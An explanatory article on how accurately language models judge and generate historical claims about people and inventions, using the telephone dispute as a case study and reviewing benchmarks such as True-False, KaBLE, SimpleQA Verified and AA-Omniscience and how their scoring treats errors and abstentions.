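# How reliable language models are on historical claims about people and inventions

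## Historical claims and how a language model comes to make them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. People ask these programs who invented the radio, when a mathematician was born or what a general did after the war, and the answers tend to be worded with equal confidence whether they are right or wrong. These answers contain historical claims, which are statements that a named person did, made, discovered or was something at some time. An example is the claim that Grace Hopper, an American computer scientist, invented the business programming language COBOL. A model's reliability on such claims depends partly on how developers train it and partly on the claim, since some questions, such as who invented the telephone, have several defensible answers, while a question about a birth date has only one right answer.

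### Two stages of training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in passages from an enormous body of text. For each prediction, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). A training algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that word slightly more probable. Many documents continue "The inventor of the telephone was" with "Alexander", so training raises the probability of "Alexander" after that phrase. To write, the model picks a probable word, adds it to the passage and predicts again.

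Pretraining text carries no true-or-false labels, as OpenAI explained in its article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), and a model trains only on examples of fluent language. It learns to predict an encyclopedia entry, a line from a novel and a mistaken blog post in the same way. Repetition may give true statements some advantage, since careful sources tend to agree with one another, but it helps popular myths too. Spelling follows rules, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow, but no rule links a person's name to their birthday. The research paper behind OpenAI's article, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), builds on this contrast to argue statistically that models should err most on facts their training text rarely contains.

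After pretraining, a model continues documents, and it may well continue a question with more questions. The second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant. Developers typically train it on sample conversations, then have people or other models compare its answers, and adjust its parameters towards the preferred ones. Kalai and colleagues cite several such methods that reduce falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Judgements about truth therefore enter at this stage, but indirectly, through the raters, who cannot reliably favour a real dissertation title over a made-up one if they cannot tell them apart.

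### Judging, generating and declining to answer

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from training alone, without a search engine or supplied documents. It is named after the model's parameters, which store it. Kalai and colleagues tested a small part of this knowledge in May 2025. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then among the best openly available models, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, and none got either right.

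These questions required the models to generate claims, as a model does when it answers a question or writes running text. Judging a claim, which means labelling a given one true or false, is easier. Someone who knows nothing about Kalai has an even chance of judging "Kalai was born on 3 July" correctly if half the claims on the test are true, but only about one chance in 365 of generating the right date. Kalai and colleagues make the general point that generating a valid statement implicitly involves judging every candidate statement that might have been generated instead. A good score on a true-or-false test is therefore weak evidence that a model will produce true claims when it writes a biography.

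A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. The three birthdays qualify because each could have been right and none came with a warning. A misspelled name, or a wrong date offered as a guess, is an error but not a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues note a common alternative definition, under which a hallucination is output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. The difference matters particularly for history, because a model that repeats a legend found in hundreds of books in its training data hallucinates by the first definition but not by the second. Some benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, use the phrase "hallucination rate" more narrowly still.

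Instead of hallucinating, a model can abstain, which means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". OpenAI sorts responses to a question with one right answer into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, and argues that hallucinations are avoidable in principle because a model can always abstain. The argument is sound, but a model that always abstained would make no errors and be useless, so an error rate means little without the share of questions the model tried to answer.

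Most benchmarks give credit only for accurate answers, and OpenAI argues that this teaches models to guess. Suppose a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A blind guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. If a wrong answer instead lost a point, a guess with probability *p* of being right would earn *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, points on average, so guessing would score better than abstaining only when *p* exceeded one half. OpenAI recommends penalties of this general kind for the main benchmarks. Its account of the incentive is convincing, but OpenAI does not measure how much of the guessing in present models comes from the scoring and how much from other parts of training.

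### What "invented" can mean

The claim "X invented Y" is less definite than a date of birth. Records of a birthday may be lost or may disagree, but everyone understands what a date of birth is. "X invented Y" can mean that X had the idea for Y first, built the first working device, held the first patent or made the first commercial success of it. Different people can meet these criteria, as happened with the telephone.

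The Library of Congress states in *Who is credited as inventing the telephone?* that others had the idea before Bell. In 1854 Charles Bourseul, a French telegraph engineer, wrote in a Paris journal that precisely reproducing the vibrations of a voice would reproduce its syllables, and suggested doing this with a disk that made and broke an electric circuit. Antonio Meucci, an Italian who settled on Staten Island in 1850, said he had made his own discovery even earlier, in Havana in 1849 or 1850. That date rests on his testimony in a lawsuit more than thirty years later, when he described from memory instruments that no longer existed.

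Who built the first working telephone depends on what counts as working. Philipp Reis, a German inventor, described an apparatus in 1861 in which each sound wave opened and closed a circuit. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Telephone Cases* of 1888, which upheld Bell's patent, Chief Justice Waite wrote of Reis, "He could sing through his apparatus, but he could not talk." A current that is only on or off can carry the pitch of a note, but it loses the finer shape of the wave, and Reis reported that consonants came through fairly well and vowels did not. Bell's method kept the current flowing and varied its strength in step with the movement of the air. The Court acknowledged that Bell had not sent intelligible speech either when he applied for his patent. His famous call to his assistant, Thomas Watson, came on March 10, 1876, three days after the patent was granted.

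Meucci's case is harder, because a U.S. court and the House of Representatives have given conflicting accounts. In *American Bell Telephone Co. v. Globe Telephone Co. and Others* (1887), Judge Wallace of the Circuit Court, S.D. New York, accepted that Meucci had experimented for years but found that he had only carried speech mechanically along a wire, much as a string telephone does. In 2002 the House, in *H. Res. 269*, stated as fact that Meucci had set up a communications link in his house and later ran a permanent one to his wife's bedroom. It resolved that "his work in the invention of the telephone should be acknowledged", but did not call him the inventor. The court's account deserves more weight on the technical point. Wallace had testimony and Meucci's own written description of 1871, which proposed to seat the two speakers on glass insulators and join them by a telegraph wire. The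 House set aside forty minutes, heard five speakers in favour and none against, and passed the resolution by voice vote, according to the History News Network. The same article quotes the historian Robert Bruce, a biographer of Bell, as saying that Meucci never understood the telephone's basic principles. Still, a patent court does not weigh evidence as a historian would, and Wallace required Meucci's side to remove all reasonable doubt that he had come first.

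Bell received the telephone patent, number 174,465, on March 7, 1876. Meucci's filing of December 1871 was a caveat, a renewable notice that an inventor intended to seek a patent. Bell's patent was titled as an improvement in telegraphy and never mentioned articulate speech by name, so the courts had to decide whether it covered the telephone, and they ruled that it did. The American inventor Elisha Gray filed a caveat for a telephone on February 14, 1876, the same day Bell applied, and reference sources disagree about who was earlier. The Library of Congress repeats an account in which Bell's papers were the fifth entry of the day and Gray's the 39th. According to Live Science's *Who invented the telephone?*, Gray's papers arrived first, but Bell's lawyers paid the fee sooner.

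Bell was also the one who succeeded commercially, although Reis had instruments on sale by the mid-1860s. The legal historian Christopher Beauchamp, quoted in Live Science, attributes Bell's lasting fame mostly to patent litigation, which won his company a legal monopoly. Another historian, Iwan Morus, also points to an appealing story about the inventor and a firm that dominated the American market for decades. If a model answers only "Bell", its answer is therefore right about the patent and the business, well supported about speech, and wrong about the idea.

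### Rival discoverers and misleading names

Like the telephone, many discoveries have been made by several people independently. The sociologist Robert Merton called these "multiples" in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), and cited a list of about 150 that two other sociologists had compiled by 1922. Merton thought discoveries become nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are working on the problem. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes a passage in which he proposed that discoveries made by only one person are the exception and need explaining. In *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), Li, Lin and Wu looked for multiples in the citation records of over 40 million journal articles, by finding influential papers that had displaced the same predecessor. Their results support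 Merton's main idea but contradict the Poisson distribution he used to model it, because a few discoveries have far more rival authors than that model allows. The method is indirect, since two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery.

The name of a discovery can also mislead a language model about who made it. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler half-jokingly proposed a law that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. Hubble's law is a standard example, since Georges Lemaître derived it two years before Edwin Hubble. A language model learns which words occur together, and "Hubble" appears with the law much more often than "Lemaître" does, but that frequency is not evidence of who came first.

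### Four types of claim

No single standard of reliability fits every historical claim, because what makes an answer good depends on the state of the historical record. Most cases fall into four types.

| Type of claim | Example | A reliable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Widely recorded | Bell received a US patent on March 7, 1876 | Confirms it without hedging |
| Rarely recorded | Adam Kalai was born on a certain day in autumn | Gives the right date, or abstains |
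| Disputed | Bell invented the telephone | Names Bell, says in what sense, and names his rivals |
| False or invented | Meucci patented the telephone in 1871 | Rejects the claim and explains that he filed a caveat |

On the disputed claim about who invented the telephone, the Library of Congress gives its readers similar advice, which is to answer "Bell" but mention Meucci and Gray. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited eleven models on 21 such disputes in *Same question, different history*. They call it erasure when a model presents one claimant as the settled inventor and names no rival. A claim counts as disputed when two or more people have documented rival claims, even if those claims are not equally strong. A reliable answer must therefore mention Meucci, but it can say that the evidence for him is thin.

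The last type includes claims about people who never existed. These claims have no correct version for a model to give, so the best reply is "I don't know of this person." The same reply would be a failure if the question were about Bell, but it might be the most anyone could reasonably expect for an obscure engineer with two lines in a trade directory. Small changes of wording can also move a claim from one type to another. "Bell patented the telephone" is widely recorded, "Bell invented the telephone" is disputed, and "Bell was the first to think of the telephone" is false.

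## Tests that ask whether a claim is true or false

The simplest way to measure what a model knows about the past is to show it a statement and ask it to answer "true" or "false". "Grace Hopper invented the COBOL programming language" should get "true", and "Levi Strauss invented the laser" should get "false". Such tests are cheap to run because a computer can mark thousands of one-word answers, and the researcher chooses exactly which facts to cover. But someone has to write the false statements and label every statement true or false, and both jobs are harder than they look when the claims are historical.

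### A test made from a list of inventors

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced the True-False dataset, which later researchers have often reused. It holds 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Azaria and Mitchell built the 876 statements on inventions from Wikipedia's list of inventors, which they treated as a table with one row per inventor. To make a true statement, they put a name and a property from the same row into a fixed sentence. To make a false one, they kept the name but took the property from another random row, drawing again if the two values matched. Country was one of the properties, so many of the statements on inventions are actually about where the inventor lived, such as "Levi Strauss lived in U.S."

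The random swap makes the test easy. The list spans centuries and many trades, so most swaps pair people with things they could not have made. The false items include "Ada Lovelace invented the modern brassiere" and "James Dyson invented the U.S.", which comes from a country listed in the wrong column. A model can reject the first without knowing who invented the brassiere if it knows roughly when Lovelace lived and what she worked on. The mistakes people make about history are more plausible, such as crediting Hubble with Lemaître's law, and a random swap will seldom produce one.

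Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, criticised the dataset on this ground and built a harder version. For each true statement, they tried every alternative value and measured the perplexity of the resulting sentence, which is low when the model assigns the wording a high probability. They kept only false sentences whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one. They also dropped a fact if its true sentence did not rank among the most probable tenth, because they assumed the model had never learned it. For OPT-6.7B, an early open model from Meta, this left 202 invention statements, half of them true.

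Swapping can also produce wrong labels, because the procedure checks only that the new value differs from the old one, not that the new statement is false. The dataset lists Austria as the country where Karl Landsteiner, the discoverer of blood groups, lived. Replacing "Austria" with "U.S." would produce a statement labelled "false", although Landsteiner spent his last two decades in New York. "Sir Humphry Davy invented the light bulb" is also labelled "false", but Davy made a metal strip glow with an electric current long before Edison was born, and some accounts credit him with the invention.

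Some of the statements labelled "true" are also flawed. One is "Galileo Galilei invented the improved telescope", but Galileo improved an instrument that others had invented, so the sentence is either badly worded or false. Even the Hopper example is a simplification, because a committee designed COBOL, drawing on an earlier language that Hopper had developed. A well-informed historian would therefore not score 100% on this test, and small differences between models near the top of the scale mean little.

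### Scores from 2023 to 2026

OPT-6.7B scored 48% on the invention statements, whether it was given three or five examples first. Random guessing on 876 statements typically misses 50% by about 1.7 points, so this score is indistinguishable from guessing. Each example was a statement from the same topic with its correct label. Azaria and Mitchell then added the statement to be judged and compared the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word. They used this method, called few-shot prompting, because the model had only been pretrained and its accuracy never rose above 52% when they simply asked it whether statements were true. Few-shot prompting didn't raise accuracy above 57% on any topic.

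At least part of that failure came from how the researchers asked, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that the model lacks the information. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations, reached 73% on the same statements with the same model.

Azaria and Mitchell also tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on a separate set of 245 statements. OPT-6.7B had written each one as a continuation of a true sentence. Three people checked the statements against the web, agreeing with one another almost 98% of the time, and slightly under half were true. GPT-4 judged 84.4% of them correctly, while OPT-6.7B with worked examples managed 50 to 51%. These sentences were looser than the templates, and some labels are debatable. For example, the checkers marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" false, though it holds in winter. The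 84.4% is not directly comparable with the 48%, which came from a different test.

*Do Large Language Models Know About Facts?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) built another early benchmark by turning about 20,000 claims from existing fact-checking collections into questions with three possible answers, "yes", "no" and "not sure enough". OPT-6.7B got about 37% right with worked examples, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, got about 47%. Random guessing would get a third right.

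Models have improved a great deal since then. KaBLE, a test of whether models can tell facts from beliefs, contains 500 true and 500 false statements on many subjects, including one on the QR code. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test with results for 15 models, and a later version covered 24. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards correctly classified 91.1% of the true statements and 91.5% of the false ones, compared with 84.8% and 71.5% for older models. In a 2026 experiment on KaBLE statements, Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model with nine billion parameters, averaged 85.3% when asked whether each statement was true.

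*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent comparison. It tested models on nine collections of claims, without access to search. It reports ROC-AUC instead of accuracy, which is the probability that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher "false" score than a randomly chosen true one. Ties count as half, so guessing scores 50 out of 100. When a model gives only a true-or-false verdict, as it was prompted to do here, ROC-AUC equals the average of its accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false ones.

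GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 84.0 across the nine collections, but its scores varied widely. It scored 99.5 on claims about which country a city is in and 92.3 on claims about companies. On claims made from another model's answers about famous and obscure subjects, it scored 84.7. A false claim of this kind is that Rollo, a tenth-century Viking leader, was the father of Sybilla of Normandy, who was born in the late eleventh century. The score fell to 76.7 on real-world claims that people had written and professional fact-checkers had examined, and to 62.8 on a similar collection in 25 languages. The model tended to score lower on claims that were less like fill-in-the-blank sentences.

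Vazhentsev and colleagues left out the inventions topic but used the companies topic from the same True-False dataset, which allows a rough comparison over time. OPT-6.7B scored 55% on the 1,200 statements about companies in 2023. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about the same size, has since reached a ROC-AUC of 89.5 on them, so better training must account for most of the gain. But some of the gain may come from the statements having been public for years. Vazhentsev and colleagues consider such template-made collections largely saturated, and suspect that test items have leaked into training data or that researchers have tuned their methods to them.

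### A model that says "true" too often

A single accuracy figure can hide a large difference between how often a model rejects true claims and how often it accepts false ones. Suzgun and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 judged 89.8% of KaBLE's true statements correctly but only 49.4% of the false ones, even though "undeterminable" also counted as a correct answer for a false statement. If a model with roughly those rates labelled 100 true and 100 false claims about inventors as either true or false, it would be right about 70% of the time overall but would accept about half of the false claims.

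| | Model answers "true" | Model answers "false" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 true claims | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 false claims | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The model correctly labels 90 of 100 true claims and 50 of 100 false ones. It therefore accepts half of the false claims, even though its overall accuracy of 70% suggests moderate knowledge. When it answers "true", it is right 90 times out of 140, or about 64% of the time. Its "false" answers are more reliable, with 50 of 60 correct, or 83%.

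Accuracy depends on the mix of true and false claims as well as on the model's error rates. In an encyclopedia article where 90 of every 100 claims are true, a model that correctly judges 90% of true claims and half of false ones would get 81 true claims and 5 false ones right, for an accuracy of 86%. A program that always answered "true" would score 90% without identifying any false claims. Test designers use equal numbers of true and false claims to expose this problem, but scores from such tests do not carry over to ordinary text, where the mix is different.

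The lean towards "true" is common in older models but not universal. OPT-6.7B leaned so strongly that Azaria and Mitchell had to correct for it, by dividing the probability of "true" by that of "false" and counting the answer as "true" only when the ratio was above its average. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, leaned towards "false" on KaBLE. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested several models in English, German and Polish for the human habit of agreeing with whatever a survey says, and instead found a lean towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. The near-equal averages for recent models on KaBLE suggest that the lean towards "true" has faded, but individual models that lean in opposite directions could also produce such averages.

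### Negation and wording

A claim and its negation cannot both be true or both be false. If a model answers "true" to both "Elisha Gray held the first telephone patent" and "Elisha Gray did not hold the first telephone patent", one verdict must be wrong, and a reader can tell this without a reference work. If the model in the table judged a claim and its negation independently, it would call both true in 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, of pairs and both false in 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Half of its paired verdicts would be contradictory, despite its 70% accuracy. Real verdicts on a pair are probably linked to some degree, so the calculation only illustrates how a bias towards one answer produces contradictions.

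Azaria and Mitchell ran a related test on OPT-6.7B. They measured the probability of each statement after "It is true that" and after "It is false that", and took the opening that gave the higher probability as the model's verdict. Because each statement was compared with itself, its length and the rarity of its words did not affect the verdict. Accuracy was 50.7% on inventions, again no better than chance, but 68.8% on companies. Braun's finding suggests a similar weakness in the answers models give, since a model that favours the word "no" will tend to say it whether asked if a claim is true or if it is false.

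KaBLE shows how much wording can affect a model's answers even when the model has the fact right. Besides asking whether a statement is true, it presents a user who says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true. Yet models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that", their accuracy dropped by only 1.6% for false beliefs.

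In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the belief question with ten open models and 18 ways of stating a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. Among the five largest models, stating 80% confidence did little harm, while stating 100% confidence cut accuracy on false claims by 18 to 48 points.

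Nguyen and Salim's explanation is that the models check whether a claim is true when the question is about the user's belief. When the written reasoning checked the claim, accuracy on false claims was 25.1%, compared with 75.8% when it did not. Some prompts might both invite checking and be harder, so this comparison alone could not establish the cause. Nguyen and Salim therefore added an instruction that forbade fact-checking, which raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for expressions such as "I believe" and "I think". An instruction that required fact-checking lowered it to 37.2%. Qwen 3.5 9B judged 85.3% of the statements correctly when asked whether they were true, but confirmed only 63.2% of the beliefs. A poor score on this part of KaBLE is therefore not evidence that a model is ignorant of history. It may even reflect a readiness to correct mistakes, which matters in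 a different way for questions that contain a false assumption.

### Familiar falsehoods

Azaria and Mitchell illustrated how repetition in training data can make a popular error more probable than a true statement. OPT-6.7B gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates". Part of the difference comes from length, since every extra word lowers a sentence's probability, but they suggest that the flat-earth sentence also appears several times in the training data. The model also gave "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" about 400 times the probability of "Jennifer Aniston is a female person", which is true but too obvious for anyone to write down. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that a claim's probability became a better guide to its truth as its subject became more popular, and failed for the least-known subjects, so it is of very little use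 for judging claims about an obscure engineer.

The best-known test of popular errors is TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced in 2021. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a myth or misconception, in 38 categories that include history and misquotations. The model writes its own answers in the main version and picks a true answer from among false ones in a multiple-choice version. The best model at the time answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, presumably because they had learned the myths more thoroughly. These models lacked today's post-training, so the result doesn't show that larger models are less truthful in general.

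TruthfulQA also has defects that make its scores hard to interpret. The test leaves out many questions because GPT-3 answered them correctly, so it exaggerates that model's error rate and is not a fair sample of questions about the world. A refusal to commit counts as truthful, which rewards evasion. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could in principle pick the right answer about 80% of the time from the options alone, without the question. A new version of TruthfulQA, released in response, offers two options per question. The questions and answers have also been on the public web for five years, so they may be in any developer's training data.

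### Claims that are partly true

The labels "true" and "false" work well for "Bell received a US patent on March 7, 1876" but poorly for "Bell invented the telephone," and a test needs a rule for claims in between. The prompt that Vazhentsev and colleagues used tells the model to answer "false" if any part of a claim is incorrect or misleading, including a slightly wrong date. Under this rule, a biography that misdated Bell's patent by one day would get the same label as one that credited the patent to someone else. A careful model might also reject "Bell invented the telephone" as misleading, and would then be marked wrong on any test whose labels come from a list of inventors.

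Hu and colleagues' third label does not solve the problem, because "not sure enough" describes missing evidence, while the evidence on the telephone is plentiful but conflicting. Finer scales come closer to solving it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which 15 models had to match the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, gave more than 6,000 political claims on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Models find such distinctions difficult. They also disagree with one another. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the fact-checking company Lenz, five leading models gave differing verdicts on 63% of claims, using a five-point scale. Such disagreement is not necessarily error, since two sensible historians might differ by a step when rating a claim about Bell.

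### Recognising a fact and producing it

Judging a claim is easier than generating an answer, as the birthday example showed, partly because a true-or-false item supplies the answer. "Elisha Otis invented the safety elevator" includes the name that a model would have to produce if asked "Who invented the safety elevator?" Servedio and colleagues cite 2025 work by Gekhman and others in which models' internal activity contained an answer that the models failed to express.

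Azaria and Mitchell explain that a model can write a sentence that it would reject if shown it afterwards, because it cannot take back a word once it has produced it. Their example is a sentence that begins "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of". The words "republic of" were a probable choice because many African countries' names follow them, but Tiztoutine is in Morocco, which is a kingdom, so no correct ending remained and the model wrote "Niger". Much the same happens when a biography reaches "was born on" and the model has no date to put there. A chatbot also usually samples from the probable words, so it will sometimes draw a wrong one by chance. A true-or-false test avoids all of these problems because the model judges a finished sentence instead of writing one.

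## Tests that ask for a name, a date or a place

In a short-answer test, a model has to produce a fact without the help of a finished sentence. One question in SimpleQA is "On what day, month, and year was Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born?", and the correct answer is June 24, 1896. Marking is fairly simple because the right answer is only a few words long. OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024, and it quickly became a standard test of parametric knowledge. Other researchers have since found it surprisingly hard to assemble questions that each have exactly one right answer, and they disagree about how to score a model that declines to answer.

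### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

SimpleQA is largely a test of historical claims. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that 32.8% of SimpleQA's questions require a date and 24.1% a person's name. At least two people had supplied web pages to support each answer, but Haas and colleagues still found wrong reference answers, near-duplicate questions and an uneven spread of topics. They cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000.

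| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning or wording | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source pages restrict AI developers | 1,855 |
| Balance the types of answer and the topics | 1,218 |
| Remove names, dates and places with conflicting sources | 1,117 |
| Remove numbers with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
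| Remove questions that leading models all get right | 1,000 |

Most of the discarded questions were not faulty. Many were repetitive, such as the 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and 809 were dropped only because the publishers of their source pages had limited how AI companies may use them. The two steps that dealt with conflicting sources removed 145 questions, about 12% of those remaining at that point. Haas and colleagues compared the original source pages with what several models found on the web. They dropped a question if the sources pointed to more than one distinct answer, and corrected the reference answer where they could. They also fixed reference dates that were more or less precise than the question required.

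The 12% probably overstates how common such conflicts were in the original test. Whenever Haas and colleagues had to choose between questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong, and a question with a wrong reference answer easily meets that condition. Removing the 145 questions raised the main score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's best model, from 54.0 to 56.5 out of 100, so some of its apparent errors had been errors in the test.

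Selecting hard questions also lowers scores. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new version than on the old one, at least partly because its own wrong answers had helped determine which questions were included. A model's 45% error rate on SimpleQA Verified also doesn't carry over to ordinary questions about people, because few users ask for details as obscure as when Mohammed Racim was born.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, built a 2,104-question test of parametric knowledge, FACTS Parametric, from questions that had interested many users. Half of the questions are private, and some read like search queries ("who played harmonica on the rockford files theme song"). They picked the least common topics, looked up each answer with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a search tool, and kept a question only if Wikipedia supported the answer and five openly available models all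 failed to give it from memory. Three people then checked each question independently. Developers are widely assumed to train on Wikipedia, so a wrong answer probably means that the model failed to recall a fact from its training data, which is harder to argue for SimpleQA. None of the five models appears in the published ranking, so the selection does not put any ranked model at a disadvantage, as it did GPT-4o.

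### Marking the answers

SimpleQA's grader is a language model that compares each answer with the reference answer and marks it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A wrong name counts as incorrect even if the tested model adds "I think". If the tested model mentions several names, the grader marks the one that model settles on, and an answer that never chooses one counts as not attempted.

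Haas and colleagues looked for weak points in the marking by having the grader mark each answer ten times and reading the answers whose marks varied most. One question asked who governed the Indian state of Assam from February to May 1949. The model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he had served until May 1950, a year longer than the question implied. Haas and colleagues told the grader to ignore such additions unless they contradict the reference answer. The rule is sensible for measuring recall, but it means that a "correct" mark applies to only one claim in a reply that may contain several. They also allowed a margin for many numerical answers, typically 1% for figures in the hundreds or thousands. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by another 1.9 points.

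The scores follow from simple counts. If a model gives *c* correct and *i* incorrect answers and leaves *a* questions unattempted, then:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *i* + *a*)
- attempted accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *i*)
- F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *a*)

F1, the main score for SimpleQA Verified, is the harmonic mean of the other two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower value. An error adds 2 to the denominator of its formula and an abstention adds only 1, so F1 penalises errors mildly. The formula implies that a guess improves a model's F1 on average whenever the guess's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an F1 of 55.6, that threshold was about 28%.

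The next table gives results from September 2025 for three models. The errors follow by subtraction from the percentages that Haas and colleagues published.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were both right about 54% of the time when they answered, but GPT-5 attempted 95% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 only 36%. Claude Opus 4 therefore has a much lower F1 score, although it made fewer than half as many errors as GPT-5. The ranking depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Claude Opus 4 by 11.7 points to 2.9 per hundred questions. If a wrong answer loses more than about 1.3 points, Claude Opus 4 scores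 higher than both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

FACTS Parametric shows the same trade-off between two OpenAI models. The older one, o3, answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly and declined 13.3% of the time. For every hundred questions, o3 gave 1.3 more right answers than GPT-5 but roughly ten more wrong ones. o3 still ranks higher on accuracy, the test's main score.

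Low scores on these tests can reflect caution as well as ignorance. The research group Epoch AI ran the test itself and reports in *SimpleQA Verified* that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when given no further instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding an instruction not to abstain, chosen after trying nine wordings on twelve models, and withdrew its earlier scores. The new scores compare knowledge more fairly, but they no longer show whether a model declines questions it would get wrong, which matters more to someone who wants a birth date and cannot check it.

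Models have improved quickly on both tests. According to Google DeepMind (2025), accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in late 2025. Cheng and colleagues report a rise from 63.2% to 76.4% between the same two models on FACTS Parametric. Google made both tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the reference answers for FACTS Parametric and marks the results. Cheng and colleagues checked the marking against a panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI, and the ranking stayed the same, so bias towards Gemini in the marking is unlikely to explain its lead. These scores are for models answering from memory. With search, models answer nearly every question on SimpleQA Verified correctly.

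### Subtracting the errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. The test began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, one of which is humanities and social sciences. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or discarded ambiguous ones. Before each question, the model receives an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Unlike the instructions in some experiments on confidence, this one does not state the penalty.

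The grader can also mark an answer as partly correct, for example if a model says 25 when the reference answer is 24.8. With *p* for the number of partly correct answers, the two main measures are:

- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

This "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, rather than the share of all its answers that are false. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that were not correct, including abstentions.

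The latest results show how different the two shares can be. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), released in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answers about 12% of the questions wrongly (79 − 67). It fails to give a correct answer to 21%, so its hallucination rate is 12 divided by 21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. About one in eight of the model's answers is false, but someone who read "57% hallucination rate" without the definition might think that most of them were.

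A model that abstains more often can have a much lower rate but still a lower net score. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models share the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 4%.

| Per 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Hypothetical cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 790 | 600 |
| Wrong | 120 | 16 |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 90 | 384 |
| Net score | 67 | 58 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |

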